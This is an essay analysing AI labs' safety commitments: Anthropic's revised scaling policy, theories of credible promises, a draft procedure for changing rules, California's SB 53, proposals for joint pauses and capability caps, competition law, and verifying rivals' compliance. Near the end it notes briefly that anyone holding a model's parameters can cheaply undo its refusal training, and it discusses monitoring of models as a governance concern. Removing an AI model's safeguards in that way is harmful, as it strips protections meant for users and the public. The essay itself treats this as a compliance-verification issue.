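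According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from AI labs are worthless. Critics ask why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic's first reason has merit, since a pause can do harm if it gives a careless rival the lead. But it justifies making the pledge conditional on what rivals do, not dropping it. Anthropic did keep something like a conditional pledge, with commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following its recommendations. Without a way to check on rivals, it may never be that confident. The second reason is weaker, because Anthropic says it responded to ambiguous results by adding the safeguards anyway, and a rule could require a pause on the same basis.

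The company also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It deserves some credit for changing the rule openly, before it had a model whose release the rule would have blocked. But this means nobody knows whether the company would have kept its old pledge.

Companies sometimes pause or delay training without a firm pledge to do so. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run that autumn. Such decisions may be welcome, but outsiders can't plan around them. A rival deciding whether to pause, or a hospital deciding how quickly to replace its old machines, needs to know beforehand what a company will do.

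### What makes a promise believable

Patell and Guest study this problem for states rather than companies in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack first. The two broad approaches they consider are attaching costs to the promise and removing the option of breaking it.

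Accepting a loss makes a promise more credible only if the loss depends on what the promiser does later. A company's large safety budget is weak evidence that it will keep a particular rule, because the money is spent whether or not it keeps the rule, and a company that intended to break the rule would gladly spend as much to look trustworthy. Patell and Guest prefer "tying hands", in which breaking the promise brings a penalty, such as a ruined reputation. They also favour having the promiser give up something first and recover it by keeping its word, for example by placing assets in escrow, where a third party holds them until the promiser has met the conditions.

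Breaking a rule doesn't pay if *qC* is larger than *G*, where *G* is what the company would earn from the breach, *q* is the probability that outsiders would detect it, and *C* is what detection would cost the company. If breaking a rule would win a contract worth $200 million and outsiders would detect half of all breaches, detection has to cost the company more than $400 million. Doubling the chance of detection would halve this figure, so auditing and penalties can partly replace each other.

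Patell and Guest give two reasons why even a large penalty for breaking a promise may not be enough to ensure that it is kept. The gain from breaking the promise may grow enormously as AI becomes more powerful, while the penalty stays the same. People's intentions also change, and so do the people in charge. Companies have both problems. A rule that costs a company little today may later prevent it from selling its most profitable product, and the executives who wrote the rule may have left by then.

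Companies should have one advantage over a state with overwhelming power in making believable promises. Such a state might no longer care what others think, but a company still has to deal with courts, customers, and employees who can resign. Companies also have a disadvantage, because a government can pressure them to break their word, as the Department of War did with Anthropic. A company that has bound itself in advance can at least say truthfully that it isn't free to agree, though this may not protect it from punishment.

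The other approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make the forbidden act difficult or impossible. For an AI developer, this could mean filtering data out of pretraining instead of only promising not to sell the resulting skill. A government can order a company to delete a contract clause within a day, but if the model never learned the skill, the government would have to wait for someone to train it.

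General research ability weakens this guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI would help with science and engineering of all kinds, and that people could use the resulting technologies without using the AI. A state could give up AI that designs weapons and still get new weapons from AI that does physics. Similarly, a company might keep knowledge of dangerous viruses out of a model, but the model could become good enough at research to work some of it out, or to help build a second model that has this knowledge. Preventing this could mean restricting much useful science.

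One option is to require each AI system to refuse to help build a successor unless the successor has the same guarantee. This would be extremely hard to do and possibly dangerous. Developers need to be able to change an AI system's goals when they discover a mistake, and a guarantee passed on to every successor would make that harder. Someone could also use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

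### Making rules hard to change quietly

A company can't make every capability impossible to build, so most rules will also need procedures that make breaking or weakening them costly. The following draft is illustrative:

> We will publish this rule and keep every earlier version online, with deleted words marked. We will give 90 days' notice before we weaken it, and say whether a customer, investor or government asked us to. The weaker rule will not apply to any model whose training began before the notice. The board's safety committee must approve the change and publish its reasons. An outside auditor will report every year on whether we kept the rule. Staff may report a suspected breach to the auditor or a regulator, and no contract with us limits that right. We will place $500 million with an independent trustee, who will return a tenth of it each year unless the auditor finds that we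 broke the rule or skipped one of these steps. We may strengthen the rule at any time.

Marking the deleted words is important because a change log can be accurate and still leave out the most important change. OpenAI's log for January 2024 mentioned clarity but not the change on military use. Anthropic does better by keeping a public list of its policy's versions, most of them with a copy that marks the changes. Readers need these marked copies because the policy changes often. It had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0.

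Notice gives staff, customers and legislators time to object before the change takes effect. The clause on models already in training removes the strongest temptation, which is to change a rule because a particular model is about to break it. A company under sudden pressure may find a 90-day wait hard to accept, but the delay also makes the promise more believable.

Board approval is useful only if the committee is willing to refuse, and members who depend on the chief executive for their seats may not be. Anthropic has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers since version 3.2 of the policy. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI gives a board committee oversight and lets employees report violations internally, but it promises outside testing only in some cases and only when it is "available and feasible".

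Under the draft, a company loses its deposit if it breaches the rule, but not if it openly amends it. A company could agree to lose the money if it weakens the rule at all, which would make the promise stronger but would also penalise it for correcting a mistake. OpenAI's blanket ban on military uses, for example, was arguably too broad. If a rule has never been tested, it is better to penalise only breaches.

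These procedures would have exposed the changes OpenAI and Google made to their rules on military work. They probably wouldn't have stopped Anthropic, which published its reasons at length and could have published them 90 days earlier.

Some of the procedures are already law. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act have started to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table compares the draft with SB 53 as California passed it in 2025.

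| Procedure | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|
| Published rules | Required of large frontier developers, for catastrophic risks |
| Change log | The developer must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Notice before a change | Not required |
| Board approval | Not required, but the developer must describe its internal governance |
| Outside audit | Not required, but the developer must describe how it uses outside assessors |
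| Protection for staff | Required for employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, with an anonymous internal channel at large developers |

States are still legislating on AI, so a company should check for newer duties, especially on audits. SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from making materially false statements about whether it is following its framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the calculation above, that penalty is 400 times too small to offset a $200 million contract, though a public finding that the company lied could cost it far more.

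The law has two larger gaps. First, it covers catastrophic risks and excludes lawful activities of the federal government, so it would not have applied to either change on military work. Second, a company can write a separate document to satisfy it. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. A company can then make modest promises in the document the law protects and more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy that it can change more freely. A legislature could close the second gap by applying the same rules on notice and honesty to any safety commitment a developer publishes.

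### Proposals to slow down together

Even with better procedures, a careful company may lose its lead to a careless one, which is the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI could advance faster than researchers' ability to understand and control it. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed and promised to match the commitment.

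On 30 November Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks or more to improve its security and alignment work first. That is a real sacrifice in an industry where a record-setting model has typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, but it doesn't oblige any other company to wait.

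On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the proposal for evolving limits on superintelligence. OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". The proposal's requirements for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does, because this has become harder as models have improved.

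Unlike a rule about a single skill, a cap on general ability doesn't require anyone to separate hacking from programming, because it limits both. But it also limits what the model can do in medicine, mathematics and every other field.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity. To calculate it, testers give a model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, before seeing it. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

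perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

Barnett favours the main alternative, a limit on the computing power used in training. Regulators can check such a limit before training starts, but it becomes outdated as methods improve. If computing needs fall by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, as estimated earlier, then after two years an unchanged limit would allow models that once needed 9 to 3,600 times the permitted computing power. A perplexity limit doesn't have this problem because perplexity measures the trained model's performance.

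However, perplexity can miss the gains that matter. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a perplexity test of that model would have given them the same score, despite the large gap in their attack skill. Companies would also have to test on the same text and make sure no model had seen it in training.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI has so far proposed only a measure, and has published its own perplexity scores over time, which others can use for comparison.

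How much the missing penalty matters depends on what rivals want. Suppose a company gets 3 points if it and its rival both pause, 1 if neither does, and 0 if it pauses alone. If continuing while the rival pauses is worth 2 points, both companies prefer a joint pause, and each should pause once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Reliable information that the other is pausing would then be enough. If continuing alone is worth 4 points, each company does better by continuing whatever the other does. Getting them to pause would then take a penalty of more than 1 point for continuing, however good their information.

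OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know what other labs are doing fits the first case. But with profits this large, at least one developer is likely in the second, so a lasting limit probably needs a law with penalties.

### Competition law

A company can usually delay its own product for any reason, but an agreement between competitors to delay theirs can look like a cartel restricting supply. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

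Sharing information about attacks or developing a common safety test is much easier to defend under antitrust law than setting release dates together. Companies can generally also lobby together for a law, even one that would limit them all. European law exempts agreements that benefit consumers, but only if the restrictions are indispensable and leave enough competition. These rules don't rule out a joint pause. In the United States, companies can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would sue, though that takes time and doesn't protect them from private lawsuits.

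Legislation like Amodei's proposal would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying a public rule instead of a private agreement. It would also answer the complaint that executives shouldn't decide how fast a technology develops. Established companies may still try to write the rules so that newcomers can't afford to comply. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, which a legislature could do by applying the requirements only to the most capable models.

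### Checking that rivals comply

Anyone verifying a limit has to establish that the models a developer has disclosed are within it and that the developer has no undisclosed models. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats both as very difficult when one state is verifying another. Between companies in one country, checking the disclosed models is more manageable, since assessors can test them and read training records. Assessors must also check the version in use, because anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply undo its refusal training.

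The second requires inspectors to know where the chips are. Barnett proposes moving all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and restricting research that would let developers get around the limit. This is more feasible now than it may be later, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. Smuggled chips, military sites that refuse inspectors, and methods for spreading one training run across many small sites would make it harder.

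A national law could impose these inspections on American companies but not on Chinese ones. If American companies stopped at their current level, Chinese developers might catch up in four to seven months, the lag AISI measured in hacking, or somewhat later if they depend on copying the leaders. Holding the limit for longer would require an agreement between governments, with inspections that each side trusts.
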